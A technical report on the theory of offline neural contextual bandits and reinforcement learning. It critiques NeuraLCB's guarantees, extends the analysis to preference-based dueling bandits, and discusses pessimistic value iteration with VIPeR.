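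Λ_n has a row for each weight. If M is the matrix whose columns are the logged features, then det(I + MMᵀ/λ) = det(I + MᵀM/λ), and the matrix on the right has only n rows. MᵀM is close to the tangent kernel matrix of the logged inputs, so the log of this determinant is at most about d̃ log(1 + N/λ). The sum of the norms is then at most about √(2n d̃ log(1 + N/λ)), and dividing by n gives a bound of √(d̃/n), up to logarithms.

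This accounts for one factor of √d̃. In the analysis of NeuralUCB, the penalty weight also grows like √d̃, so the bound has a factor of d̃. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues present their factor of √d̃ instead of d̃ as an improvement, and it comes entirely from their choice of β_t.

### A penalty that vanishes with width

The penalty weight β_t contains the factor m^(−1/2), where m is the network width. One of the proof's conditions keeps n^(5/3) m^(−1/6) below a constant, so m must be at least of order n¹⁰, which is 10⁴⁰ for 10,000 records. Leaving aside the depth, λ₀, the number of actions and constants, β_t is then about n/√m, or 10^(−16). NeuraLCB with the theorem's settings is therefore a greedy learner, except when two actions' predicted rewards agree to about 15 decimal places and pessimism can change the choice between them.

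This is surprising, because greedy learners can fail under single-policy coverage even in a simple bandit, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) illustrates. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces pessimism in the setting with one context, where C is one over the probability that a record contains the best arm. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.6, and the other gives 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Each of n records contains the second arm with probability 1/n, so C is barely above 1. The second arm appears exactly once with probability about 37%, and in 30% of those cases its reward is 1. A learner that compares sample averages then chooses it and loses 0.3 in expected reward, so the learner's overall expected loss is at least 0.03 however large n is.

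A penalty based on counts prevents this. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) uses √(4 log(2SA/δ)/k) for an action with k records, where S and A are the numbers of contexts and actions. At δ = 0.05, the penalty is 4.2 for the arm with one record and 0.04 for an arm with 10,000. The penalty shrinks as records accumulate, but not as the model gets larger. Learners without pessimism can also succeed, but they need broader coverage in the log or a more favorable problem. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reports that earlier work proved fast rates for these learners when the log covers all policies and a penalty keeps the learned policy near a reference policy. If the log covers only the reference policy, the number of samples required grows exponentially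 as this penalty weakens.

The two-armed example does not directly contradict the theorem, because NeuraLCB's network does not compute sample averages. A single gradient step moves the prediction for a rare arm only a little, and the regularization pulls it back towards zero, but the proof uses neither effect.

The appendix derives β_t by bounding two distances from w₀. Some weights w* have a linearized output equal to the true mean reward on all N inputs and lie within √(2N/(λ₀m)) of w₀. Small step sizes keep the trained weights w_t within √(t/(λm)) of w₀. By the triangle inequality, the distance from w_t to w* is at most the sum of these bounds, and multiplying that sum by the square root of the largest eigenvalue of Λ_t gives β_t, apart from a factor of √2. The derivation doesn't require the gradient steps to reduce the error, so an untrained network, whose distance from w₀ is zero, would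 satisfy the same bound.

The next step turns the distance between weights into an error in predicted reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the linearized prediction at x is off by at most

β_t ‖∇f(x; w_t)‖_{Λ_t⁻¹} = √m · β_t ‖g_t(x)‖_{Λ_t⁻¹}.

The appendix has β_t ‖g_t(x)‖_{Λ_t⁻¹} instead and so loses a factor of √m. The printed version cannot be right, because the first policy, π̂₁, uses no reward data, yet the printed bound on its loss in the first context goes to zero as the width grows with n fixed. If two actions have rewards 1 and 0, swapping the rewards does not change π̂₁, so its loss is 1 in one of the two problems.

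Restoring √m makes the penalty independent of the width, but far too large. Take two actions with perpendicular features of length 1, logged 2,500 and 7,500 times, and set λ, λ₀, L and c to 1. The penalties are about 483 and 279, while rewards lie between 0 and 1. The learner therefore takes the more frequent action regardless of the logged rewards, and the guaranteed error grows in proportion to √n. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) proves that copying the most frequent action can fail. In its example, which has two states and two actions, only one action in the first state earns a reward, but the log contains the other action slightly more often in that state. For a coverage coefficient C between 1 and 2, the loss approaches C − 1 as the log grows.

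A separate problem is that the label noise scale R appears in neither β_t nor the final error bound. It enters the proof only through a bound on |r_t|, which limits the step size. No error bound that omits R can hold for every R. With n fixed and enough noise, a learner cannot tell from the log which of two actions has reward 1 and which has reward 0, so any learner loses about half a point or more in at least one of the two possible cases.

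A repaired proof would also need to address the training rule. Ridge regression adds its regularization term once for the whole log, so the term matters less as n grows. NeuraLCB adds the full term to the loss for each record, so its influence does not shrink. In an idealized linear model with perpendicular features of length 1, the prediction for an action with reward r that makes up a fraction p of the log settles at pr/(p + λ). Suppose the best action has reward 1 and makes up 25% of the log, and the other has reward 0.6 and makes up 75%. With λ = 1, the smallest value the theorem allows, the predictions settle at 0.20 and 0.26. The greedy choice is then the worse action, which loses 0.4 at any log length, although C is only 4. This is not a formal counterexample, because repeating the same two inputs makes the kernel matrix singular and the tangent features of real inputs are not exactly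 perpendicular.

In standard confidence intervals for ridge regression, the noise contributes a width of order R√d̃, up to logarithms, and the size of w* adds another term. With a penalty of this size, the rest of the argument would give an error of order C·d̃/√n for a fixed noise level, if the trained network stays close to the ridge solution. The printed proof does not establish the smaller bound C√(d̃/n).

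### A kernel matrix that must not be singular

The theorem's conditions also conflict with one of the examples meant to show that d̃ can be small. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues note that d̃ grows only logarithmically with n if the kernel has a finite spectrum, meaning finitely many nonzero eigenvalues. But the kernel matrix then has no more nonzero eigenvalues than the kernel does, however many inputs there are. If the kernel has 50 and each context has 30 actions, two records give 60 inputs, so the matrix is singular from the second record on and λ₀ is zero. A repeated context in the log also makes the matrix singular.

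The conflict is milder if the eigenvalues shrink without reaching zero. The theorem allows λ₀ to depend on n. A smaller λ₀ increases the required width, since the proof needs m to be at least of order N⁴/λ₀⁴, ignoring the depth and a logarithm, but λ₀ does not appear in the final bound. The table compares two rates of decay for N = 10,000 inputs and λ = 1, where the i-th eigenvalue is either N/i² or N/2^i.

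| i-th eigenvalue | d̃ | Smallest eigenvalue | N⁴/λ₀⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| N/i² | 33 | 0.0001 | 10³² |
| N/2^i | 6.4 | about 10^(−3,006) | about 10^(12,041) |

Faster eigenvalue decay reduces the effective dimension but requires a much wider network. With exponential decay, the required width is polynomial in 1/λ₀, as in the theorem, but exponential in n. With eigenvalues N/i², the width stays polynomial in n, but the log-determinant grows like √N, so the claimed error falls only as n^(−1/4).

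The proof first uses λ₀ to keep w* close to w₀, though one could instead assume that the true reward has a moderate norm in the kernel's function space. It uses λ₀ again to show that a finite network's kernel is close enough to its infinite-width limit. A proof for singular matrices would have to replace both steps.

### What the experiments tested

Nguyen-Tang and colleagues compared NeuraLCB with five other learners. NeuralGreedy trains the same network but ignores uncertainty. Two more learners, one pessimistic and one greedy, fit a linear model to the network's gradient features, frozen at initialization. The last two are both pessimistic, and one uses a linear model of the raw inputs while the other uses a standard kernel.

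The synthetic problems had 20-dimensional contexts, 30 actions and up to 10,000 records. Their reward functions were a squared projection of the input, a quadratic form and a cosine, each with added noise. The network had two layers and width 20. The other problems were public datasets converted into bandits, with a network of width 100 and up to 15,000 records. The researchers ran every experiment ten times and measured suboptimality on 10,000 fresh contexts. The behaviour policy was the same throughout and chose actions at random 10% of the time.

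| Dataset | Context dimension | Actions | Instances | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 22 | 2 | 8,124 | 5 for eating an edible mushroom; 5 or −35, equally likely, for a poisonous one; 0 for not eating |
| Statlog | 9 | 7 | 43,500 | 1 for the correct class, otherwise 0 |
| Adult | 94 | 14 | 45,222 | 1 for the correct class, otherwise 0 |
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 70,000 | 1 for the correct class, otherwise 0 |

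The learners with frozen gradient features, both pessimistic and greedy, did badly on every problem. The trained networks did far better. NeuralGreedy clearly beat the linear models on the synthetic problems and roughly matched NeuraLCB on the squared projection. On the real datasets, NeuraLCB beat NeuralGreedy by a large margin, although the two networks differed only in how they chose actions. The linear model of the raw inputs was competitive on Mushroom, and the standard kernel was competitive on Adult.

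The failure of frozen features matters because the theorem treats the network as nearly linear in those features. The trained networks must have succeeded in some other way, most likely by learning better features. This does not show that frozen features would fail at the widths the theorem requires. On the synthetic problems, the network had only 420 weights (excluding layer normalization) for 300,000 inputs, so its kernel matrix was highly singular. The researchers also replaced Λ with its diagonal to save computation. If they used that diagonal to fit the frozen-feature models, the fits were not proper ridge regression, because tangent features are strongly correlated.

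The pessimism in the experiments also differed from the theorem's. The researchers chose a constant β between 0.01 and 10 by grid search, set λ = 0.1, trained with Adam and returned the latest policy rather than a random one. The gains over NeuralGreedy are evidence for a penalty of noticeable size, but the theorem's settings would not produce one. NeuralGreedy had no parameter corresponding to β to tune.

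Another experiment used logs from an adaptive behaviour policy. On Statlog and MNIST, this policy followed the best policy 10% of the time and an online linear learner the rest of the time, which keeps C_emp at or below 10. NeuralGreedy got worse, especially on MNIST, while NeuraLCB still did well. The researchers also compared one gradient step per record with 100 steps on random batches of 50 earlier records. The batches helped on the cosine problem, but the single steps did better on all the real datasets tested. The researchers suspect that the batches led to overfitting.

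### Several rewards at once

A recommender system may have to balance engagement against diversity, and the right balance may be unknown when training begins. Cheng, Lai and colleagues, in *Offline Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026), extend NeuraLCB to records with J rewards each. Their algorithm, OffMOB, trains one network per reward and computes a separate lower bound for each. At deployment, the user supplies weights v₁, …, v_J that add up to 1, and the policy picks the action that minimizes

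max over i of v_i (z_i* − LCB_i(x_a)),

where z_i* is the best expected value of reward i that any policy can achieve in that context. Suppose that three actions have reward pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), all known exactly. The best achievable values are then 1 and 1. With equal weights, the three actions score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, and the policy picks the third. With weights 0.9 and 0.1, they score 0.1, 0.9 and 0.36, and it picks the first.

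The log must now cover the best policy for every choice of weights with the same coefficient C. If each of 20 actions is the only optimal choice for some weights in the same context, C is at least 20, because at least one of those actions has probability 1/20 or less in the log. Under this condition, Cheng and colleagues state an error of order J·C√(d̃ log(N/λ)/n), plus a term for the confidence level.

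The paper does not include a proof. Its algorithm uses the same rescaled gradient penalty as NeuraLCB, so a similar proof would have to deal with the missing √m. The algorithm also returns the final networks instead of a random earlier policy, but the online-to-batch argument bounds only the average over all the policies. The decision rule depends on the values z_i*, which a learner with only logged data doesn't know. Estimating them by the highest predicted reward would bring back the greedy learner's error.

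The experiments used three types of reward function, 30 actions, a network of width 50 and at most 2,000 synthetic records, with five runs per setting. OffMOB had the lowest suboptimality on all three reward types, and it kept its lead on the squared projection as the noise scale varied from 0.01 to 0.5. With frozen gradient features, pessimistic and greedy choice gave almost the same results. Cheng and colleagues conclude that pessimism does not help when the model cannot represent the rewards, because the model's uncertainty estimates are then also unreliable.

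## Replacing rewards by comparisons in an offline neural bandit

When each record in the log holds a context, two actions and a label for the preferred action, instead of a context, one action and its reward, the loss, the features and the width of the confidence interval change. The bandit and the measure of suboptimality stay the same.

### Fitting a network to winners

Let x_i¹ and x_i⁰ describe the two actions in record i together with their context, and let y_i be 1 if the first action won and 0 otherwise. Verma and colleagues train the network by minimizing, up to a constant factor,

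Σ_i −log σ( f(winner_i; w) − f(loser_i; w) ) + (mλ/2)‖w − w₀‖².

With squared loss, a record's gradient is the prediction error times the tangent features of the logged action. With logistic loss, it is the error in the predicted probability times the *difference* between the two actions' features. To write this in the linearized model, let g(x) = m^(−1/2)∇f(x; w₀), z_i = g(x_i¹) − g(x_i⁰) and u = √m(w − w₀). The untrained network outputs zero, so the predicted reward is ⟨g(x), u⟩, and at the minimum

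Σ_i ( σ(⟨z_i, u⟩) − y_i ) z_i + λu = 0.

This equation has no closed-form solution because σ is nonlinear, whereas the corresponding equation in ridge regression can be solved by inverting a matrix. The proof therefore uses the slope of σ.

Let γ be the link slope. If two candidate reward functions disagree by v about the gap between two actions, their predicted probabilities may differ by as little as γv. An error in the probability can therefore correspond to an error 1/γ times as large in the reward gap. In the proof, the covariance matrix becomes Λ = (λ/γ)I + Σ_i z_i z_iᵀ, and the label-noise part of the confidence width gains a factor of 1/γ. The last column of the table shows how many times longer the log must be than at a slope of 0.25 to cancel this factor.

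| Largest reward difference | Link slope γ | 1/γ | Relative log length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 9.5 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 57 | 200 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 405 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 0.00034 | 2,983 | 560,000 |

Zhou and colleagues note that this factor, which grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, appears in nearly all existing results for human feedback. Part of it comes from the method of proof. A label for a pair with reward difference v has variance σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), which equals the slope at v, so labels are less noisy where the slope is small. If N labellers compare two replies whose rewards differ by 6, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 20/√N, not 405/√N. The proof does not account for this lower noise, and it uses the slope at the flattest point of the curve for every pair.

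Zhu and colleagues show that, for linear rewards and a long enough log, no learner can guarantee an error below a constant times the coverage norm times √(d/n). This lower bound matches their upper bound in the coverage norm, d and n, but it does not contain 1/γ, so it leaves open how much of that factor is necessary.

A better choice of pairs can reduce the standard error. Suppose again that two replies differ in reward by 6, and that a third reply lies halfway between them. If half the labellers compare the first reply with the middle one and half compare the middle one with the last, the standard error of the total difference is about 9.4/√N, less than half that of the direct comparison. An offline learner can't choose the pairs, so whoever collects the log would have to do this.

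A small slope also makes wrong labels more harmful. Zhou and colleagues allow an adversary to inspect the data and change a fraction α of the labels. Their confidence width then contains a term of order √α/γ, which doesn't shrink as the logged dataset grows. With 1% of the labels changed and γ = 0.105, this term is about 0.95 before constants.

### A confidence bound for reward differences

Verma and colleagues prove their bound for a learner that picks two of K actions in each of T rounds. Let ŵ be the weights trained on the rounds before t, and build Λ from the same rounds. If the network is wide enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every round and every two actions x and x′ available in it,

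| [r(x) − r(x′)] − [f(x; ŵ) − f(x′; ŵ)] | ≤ β‖g(x) − g(x′)‖_{Λ⁻¹} + 2ε,

where β = (1/γ)√(d̃ + 2 log(1/δ)) + B√(λ/γ) + 1.

Here ε is the linearization error, and B bounds √m times the distance from w₀ to weights that reproduce the true rewards. The theorem assumes rewards between −1 and 1. The required width grows like γ^(−3) as the slope γ falls. Unlike the penalty weight of Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, β does not vanish as the network gets wider.

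Verma and colleagues also treat binary labels for single actions, such as whether a user clicked, where a positive label has probability σ(r(x)). Their bound for this case covers the reward itself, not only reward differences. It still contains 1/γ, so this factor comes from the binary labels and not from comparing actions in pairs.

In an appendix on human feedback, they claim that the theorem guarantees the quality of a learned reward model. The model is trained with the same loss on pairs of replies, so the theorem bounds the error in its reward differences, and they suggest using this bound to evaluate reward models. Its usefulness depends on the parameters and the data. With d̃ = 50, δ = 0.05 and λ = B = 1, reward differences are at most 2, so γ = 0.105 and β is about 75. The bound improves on this maximum of 2 only when the norm it multiplies is below about 0.027. For a feature difference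 of length 1, that takes about 1,400 comparisons in the same direction.

The claim also concerns the reward model and not the policy that developers train with it, which can still favour badly covered replies.

The language-model experiment in the same paper tests a different use, choosing which pairs to compare during data collection. For each prompt, ChatGPT wrote 50 replies, and the algorithm chose two of them to compare. A reward model trained earlier on human preferences served as the true reward. The neural learners chose replies with higher average reward than linear learners or random choice did, which is evidence that they choose pairs well. The paper's synthetic experiments used a fixed multiplier of 1 on the uncertainty term, while the theorem's formula would give about 24 in the example above.

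### Which steps survive on a fixed log

Much of the proof does not depend on who chose the pairs. Weights that reproduce the true rewards exist for any finite list of inputs with a nonsingular kernel matrix, and the bound on how far training moves the weights still holds. The untrained network gives each action a 50% chance of winning, so its loss on n records is n log 2. If training does not increase the loss, the regularizer alone cannot exceed n log 2, so √m‖w − w₀‖ ≤ √(2n log 2/λ). For 10,000 records and λ = 1, the bound is about 118.

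The treatment of noise also still applies, provided the label's deviation from its true probability averages zero given the pair and all earlier records. This condition holds even when the behaviour policy is adaptive, but it may fail if someone filtered the log after seeing the labels. For example, if developers keep only the comparisons in which a newer model beat an older one, every remaining label favours the newer model, and the network learns a large gap whatever the true gap is.

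The pairs in one ranking share the same noise, so Zhu and colleagues treat each ranking of K replies as one record. They obtain a bound of the same form, where n is the number of rankings. They also find that splitting rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, gives a valid estimator, but fitting the probability of the whole ranking is more efficient as n grows.

One step in the proof by Verma and colleagues needs repair whether or not the log is fixed. They define γ as the smallest slope over the *true* reward differences, but the proof also uses it at the *fitted* differences, which may be larger. Suppose two replies have perpendicular features of length 1 and rewards that differ by 2. If they are compared 20 times, the better reply wins every comparison with probability about 8%. When it does, and λ = 1, the fitted difference is about 2.65, where the slope is 0.062, compared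 with 0.105 at the true difference. Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem in the linear case by fitting only weights within a fixed distance of zero and taking the smallest slope over all the differences those weights can predict.

The online argument that turns the confidence bound into a small loss does not work offline. The online algorithm compares the action with the highest predicted reward against the action with the highest upper confidence bound relative to it. This keeps the loss in each round to at most 1.5 times the confidence width of the compared pair, apart from linearization error. Each comparison then shrinks the width in its own direction, so the total loss grows slowly. With a fixed log, the algorithm cannot request labels for uncertain pairs, so a coverage assumption has to replace the optimistic choice.

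### Theorems in which the learner still chooses

A limited literature search in October 2026 found no published theorem that combines a neural tangent kernel, a fixed log of comparisons and a pessimistic policy, though one may exist. Zhan and colleagues' guarantee for general reward classes could in principle apply to a class of networks, but it does not cover their training by gradient descent.

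*Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Mehta, Neopane and colleagues, 2023) uses "offline" to mean that learning and deployment are separate phases, so poor actions are not penalized during learning. The learner picks the context and both actions in every round, so the setting is not the exact match that the title suggests. It chooses the context where its optimistic and pessimistic estimates of the best achievable value differ most, takes the most promising action there and compares it with a uniformly random one.

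Mehta and colleagues avoid logistic loss by comparing each action with a random opponent. An action's Borda value is its chance of beating such an opponent. Each label is an unbiased measurement of this value, so kernel ridge regression applies directly. The error after T comparisons is of order L₁(B + Φ√(log(1/δ)))/√T, where Φ is the information gain and B bounds the norms of the reward and the Borda function. The constant L₁ converts Borda values back into rewards and can be as large as 1/γ, so the bound still depends on the link slope. The bound holds in the worst context without a coverage coefficient because the learner can choose to sample wherever it is uncertain. In synthetic experiments with 500 comparisons, this learner had lower median and maximum regret than two learners that drew contexts at random.

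The regression could work on a fixed log if the behaviour policy had drawn the second action in each pair uniformly at random. The error bound would not carry over, because it depends on the choice of contexts.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, train networks on comparisons whose labels arrive late or never. Their learner also works online and picks the second action optimistically. The method assumes a known probability that a label arrives within the waiting period, and divides each arrived label by it to correct for the missing ones. If 80% of labels arrive, a recorded win for the first action counts 1.25 times. In a finished log, the delays no longer matter, and an offline learner can drop the unlabelled pairs if the reason a label is missing has nothing to do with which action won. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural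 Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) likewise concerns feedback that the learner actively collects.

### A pessimistic bound in the linearized model

The bound below combines the confidence argument of Verma and colleagues with the policy argument that Zhou and colleagues use for linear rewards. Both arguments are published, but the combination is original to this report. The bound applies only to the linearized network.

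Assume that r(x) = ⟨g(x), u*⟩ for every possible input, up to a constant that may differ between contexts, and that ‖u*‖ ≤ B. Given the pairs, the labels are independent and follow the Bradley–Terry model. Let û minimize the regularized logistic loss F over the ball ‖u‖ ≤ B, and let γ be the smallest slope at any reward difference that weights in this ball can predict. Then

γ‖û − u*‖²_Λ ≤ ⟨∇F(û) − ∇F(u*), û − u*⟩ ≤ −⟨∇F(u*), û − u*⟩ ≤ ‖∇F(u*)‖_{Λ⁻¹} ‖û − u*‖_Λ.

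The first inequality holds because the second derivative of F is at least γΛ throughout the ball. The second holds because û minimizes F over a ball that contains u*, and the third is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Dividing by γ‖û − u*‖_Λ leaves the gradient at the true weights, which is λu* minus the sum of the label noise times z_i. The same concentration inequality that Verma and colleagues use then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

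‖û − u*‖_Λ ≤ β, with β = (1/γ)√(D + 2 log(1/δ)) + B√(λ/γ),

where D = log det(I + (γ/λ) Σ_i z_i z_iᵀ).

D depends only on the logged pairs, while the d̃ of Verma and colleagues counts every pair of available actions.

Next, compare each policy π with a reference policy π_ref. Let

v_π = E_{s∼ρ}[ g(s, π(s)) − g(s, π_ref(s)) ],

so that the true advantage of π over the reference is ⟨v_π, u*⟩. The learner picks the policy π̂ with the largest lower bound, ⟨v_π, û⟩ − β‖v_π‖_{Λ⁻¹}. By the same argument as for single actions in the linear case, the suboptimality of π̂ relative to any target policy π is at most

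2β ‖ E_{s∼ρ}[ g(s, π(s)) − g(s, π_ref(s)) ] ‖_{Λ⁻¹}.

This has the same form as the linear theorem of Zhou and colleagues, with D in place of the number of features. Λ grows in proportion to n in the directions that the log covers, so the norm falls as 1/√n there. The learner can compute the norm from the n × n matrix of inner products between the logged differences, so it doesn't need to invert a matrix with one row per weight.

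The bound is loose even in a very simple case. Suppose one prompt has two replies with perpendicular features of length 1. The target gives one reply, the reference gives the other, and the log contains 10,000 comparisons between them. With B = √2, reward differences are at most 2. At λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, D is 7.6, β is about 40 and the guaranteed error is 0.79, but the standard error of the estimated difference is at most 0.031. Reducing the guaranteed error to 0.1 would take about 800,000 comparisons.

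The bound becomes uninformative when coverage is poor. In the earlier log of four replies, only 1% of the 10,000 comparisons pair reply 1 or 2 with reply 3 or 4. If the target gives reply 1 and the reference gives reply 3, the same formula gives a bound of about 9.5, although no policy can lose more than 2.

### What a neural proof would have to add

The assembled bound assumes that the learner finds the minimum of a convex problem. A network's training loss is not convex, and Verma and colleagues assume that training ends at weights where its gradient is exactly zero. In practice, training stops earlier. In the linearized model, a leftover gradient adds its Λ⁻¹ norm divided by γ to the confidence width, so the link slope amplifies optimization errors as well as label errors. A full proof would need to show that gradient descent on the logistic loss makes this term small while the weights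 stay near w₀. The limit of 118 in the earlier example is too loose, since it grows like √n while the true weights in the linearized model stay within B. The network must be extremely wide for the linearization to hold over such a long distance.

An offline guarantee would also have to cover contexts that are not in the log. The weights in the theorem of Verma and colleagues reproduce the true reward only on inputs from the T rounds, but suboptimality is an average over all contexts drawn from ρ. To close this gap, one could assume that the reward has norm at most B in the kernel's function space, then prove that the linearization error is uniformly small over unit-norm inputs.

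Another approach is online-to-batch conversion, which trains one network on each initial part of the log. Suppose the behaviour policy draws the two actions independently, the reference policy is the rule that drew the second action, and the rule that drew the first covers the target policy with density ratio C. The summation argument for numerical rewards then suggests an error of order C·d̃/(γ√n), up to constants and logarithms. The learner would have to train n networks, and the earlier gaps in the slope and the training argument would remain.

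A further difficulty is that the learned policy depends on the same log as the reward model. It chooses actions with high lower bounds, so it tends to pick those whose rewards the model overestimates. This does no harm in the linearized model, because the bound on ‖û − u*‖_Λ covers all policies at once. For a network, the linearization error must also be small for every action the policy might choose. Verma and colleagues handle K actions per round by requiring the network's width to grow at least as fast as K⁴. When an action is a whole written reply, K is the number of possible replies, so a usable proof would need to avoid treating each reply separately.

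## Neural value iteration, with step rewards and with one label per trajectory

In a process with H steps, a learner can reuse the bandit methods by working backwards from the last step, a procedure called value iteration. At step h, the regression target for a logged record is

r_h + V̂_{h+1}(s_{h+1}),

where V̂_{h+1}(s) is the estimated value of state s at the next step. For a fixed function V, the target's mean is

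(B_h V)(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + E[ V(s_{h+1}) | s_h = s, a_h = a ].

The Bellman operator B_h maps next-step values to current ones. Bandit proofs don't need an equivalent operator because a bandit's targets are observed rewards.

### A target that is itself an estimate

A reward network in a bandit has to represent only the true reward, whereas a value network has to represent B_h V̂_{h+1} for whatever estimate V̂_{h+1} the later steps produce, which is why theorists assume completeness. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) states a strong form, Bellman completeness, which requires the function class to contain B_h V for every function V bounded by H, including functions that are not the value of any policy.

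Without completeness, a small error can grow at every step of value iteration, as the following example shows. Each step has one state and two actions with features 1 and 2, all rewards are zero, and the learner fits values of the form w·φ. The true values are zero, so w = 0 represents them exactly. Suppose noise gives the last step a small positive weight w. The larger estimated value there is 2w, so both actions at the previous step have target 2w. No multiple of the features (1, 2) equals (2w, 2w), and if the log contains both actions equally often, least squares gives the weight 6w/5. The error grows by 20% at each earlier step, so it is about 32 times larger after 19 steps. Adding a constant feature makes the class complete in this example, and the error then stays at 2w.

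For neural networks, completeness limits how abruptly the environment's behavior can change between nearby inputs. *VIPeR* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2023) assumes that, for every V with values between 0 and H + 1, B_h V is the output of an infinitely wide two-layer network whose weight function has size at most B. Such an output changes by at most B‖x − x′‖ between inputs x and x′. Suppose two inputs 0.01 apart lead with certainty to different states. With H = 10, a function V can be 11 on one of these states and 0 on the other, so B_h V differs by at least 10 between the inputs and B must be at least 1,000. Random transitions that vary smoothly with the input allow a much smaller B.

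The learned target also invalidates the usual argument about noise. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 states with equal probability, and the log contains 100 records of it, which visit 63 different states on average. A function fixed in advance that equals 1 on 63 of the states and 0 elsewhere averages about 0.63 in the log, give or take 0.05. A function chosen after looking at the log could equal 1 on exactly the visited states, so it would average 1 in the log even though its true average would still be about 0.63. V̂_{h+1} is learned from the same trajectories as the next states on which the learner evaluates it, so a proof must rule out this kind of overfitting.

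One solution is to prove the error bound for every function that V̂_{h+1} could be. The covering number N_ε of a class is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within ε of one of them everywhere. Taking a union bound over these functions adds a term of order H√(log N_ε) to the confidence width. Another solution is to split the n trajectories into H groups and use a different group for each step. V̂_{h+1} is then independent of the data used to train step h, so the confidence width no longer depends on the covering number. However, each step has only n/H trajectories, which multiplies the error by √H.

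Nguyen-Tang and Arora prefer splitting because √(log N_ε) can grow with the number of trajectories n. For two-layer ReLU networks with d-dimensional inputs, they give a growth rate of n^(2/(αd − 1)), for some α between 0 and 1. With d = 20, α close to 1 and 10,000 trajectories, this is about 2.6, which is less than √H ≈ 3.2 for ten steps. Splitting therefore helps most when inputs have few dimensions or the number of trajectories is very large.

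Errors also add up over the steps. Let Q̂_h be the pessimistic estimate at step h and δ_h = B_h V̂_{h+1} − Q̂_h its error after one step of lookahead. If the learned policy π̂ always takes the action with the highest Q̂_h, then

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ Σ_h E_{π*}[δ_h] − Σ_h E_{π̂}[δ_h].

Pessimism makes every δ_h nonnegative, so one can drop the second sum, which runs over states that may be rare in the log. The first sum has H terms, each proportional to H because targets can be as large as H, so even the best bounds of this type contain H².

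Many practical algorithms use a single network for all steps and let its targets move while it trains. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, use the tangent kernel K to explain why this can fail. They discount the next state's value by a factor γ < 1. With a single record x, whose next state and greedy action form the input x*, the error grows without limit if γK(x*, x) > K(x, x), because a gradient step that raises the prediction by 1 then raises its target by more than 1. In one experiment, they fitted a line to the inverse of the predicted value between training steps 450 and 500. The line reached zero at training step 605, where training collapsed. The two algorithms below avoid this feedback by training a separate network for each step and fixing V̂_{h+1} before training the network for step h.

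### Pessimism from added noise

The algorithm of Nguyen-Tang and Arora, VIPeR (value iteration with perturbed rewards), needs a reward at every step. It replaces the explicit penalty with an ensemble of networks. Working backwards from the last step, it does the following at step h:

1. It forms the targets r_h + V̂_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) for the trajectories in group h.
2. It makes M copies of this dataset and adds independent normal noise of standard deviation σ to every target. It also perturbs the regularization term, then trains one two-layer ReLU network on each copy by gradient descent.
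3. It takes the lowest of the M predictions for each state and action, clips it to a range that starts at zero, and chooses the action with the highest result.

The noise produces a penalty because a linearized network's predictions are linear in its targets. Perturbing the targets adds normal noise to the prediction at x, with a standard deviation of about σ‖g(x)‖_{Λ⁻¹} when λ is close to 1, where g(x) denotes the tangent features. An explicit penalty would use the same norm. The M networks' predictions are close together where the log has good coverage and more spread out elsewhere, so their minimum falls further below their average where coverage is poor.

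The earlier log of three actions illustrates the effect. The greedy learner picked action C, which had no records. With σ = 1 and ten copies, the lowest prediction lies on average 1.54 standard deviations below the unperturbed one:

| Action | Estimate | Standard deviation | Average minimum of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.594 | 0.100 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.750 | 0.500 | −0.02 |
| C | 0.956 | 0.405 | 0.33 |

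Action A has the highest average minimum, as it had the highest lower bound before.

A single copy falls at least one standard deviation below the unperturbed prediction with probability 15.9%. For every step, state and action, VIPeR needs at least one of its M copies to fall that low. The theorem uses M = log(HSA/δ)/0.173, where S and A are now the numbers of states and actions. For ten steps, a million state–action pairs and δ = 0.05, M is 111. Even with 10⁸² pairs, which Nguyen-Tang and Arora compare to the number of atoms in the observable universe, M is only about 1,100.

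Let n′ = n/H be the number of trajectories in each group. The noise level in the theorem is

σ = 1 + B√λ + (H + 1)√( d̃ log(1 + n′/λ) + 2 + 2 log(3H/δ) ),

where d̃ is the largest effective dimension of any step. Unlike the d̃ of NeuraLCB, it counts only logged inputs, not every available action. If the networks are wide enough and completeness holds, then with high probability

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ (2σ̃CH/√n′) ( √(2d̃ log(1 + n′/λ) + 1) + √(log(H/δ)/λ) ) + terms of order H/n′,

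up to logarithms in the last terms, with σ̃ = σ(1 + √(2 log(SAH/δ))). The coverage coefficient C is the state–action ratio C_sa for the best policy.

For moderate B, the bound is of order C·H^(5/2)·d̃/√n. The noise level contributes a factor of H√d̃, and the sum of the norms over the log contributes another √d̃ by the determinant argument from the bandit case. Summing over steps contributes H, and splitting the log contributes √H. The theorem also allows later trajectories to depend on earlier ones, so the earliest group of trajectories trains the last step and later groups train earlier steps. This order ensures that V̂_{h+1} never depends on trajectories collected after those in group h.

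For the bound to shrink, the effective dimension d̃ must still grow more slowly than √n′. Nguyen-Tang and Arora give a worst-case d̃ of order n′^((d+1)/(2d)) for d-dimensional inputs. Dividing this by √n′ leaves n′^(1/(2d)), which grows with n′, so in the worst case the bound never improves with more data.

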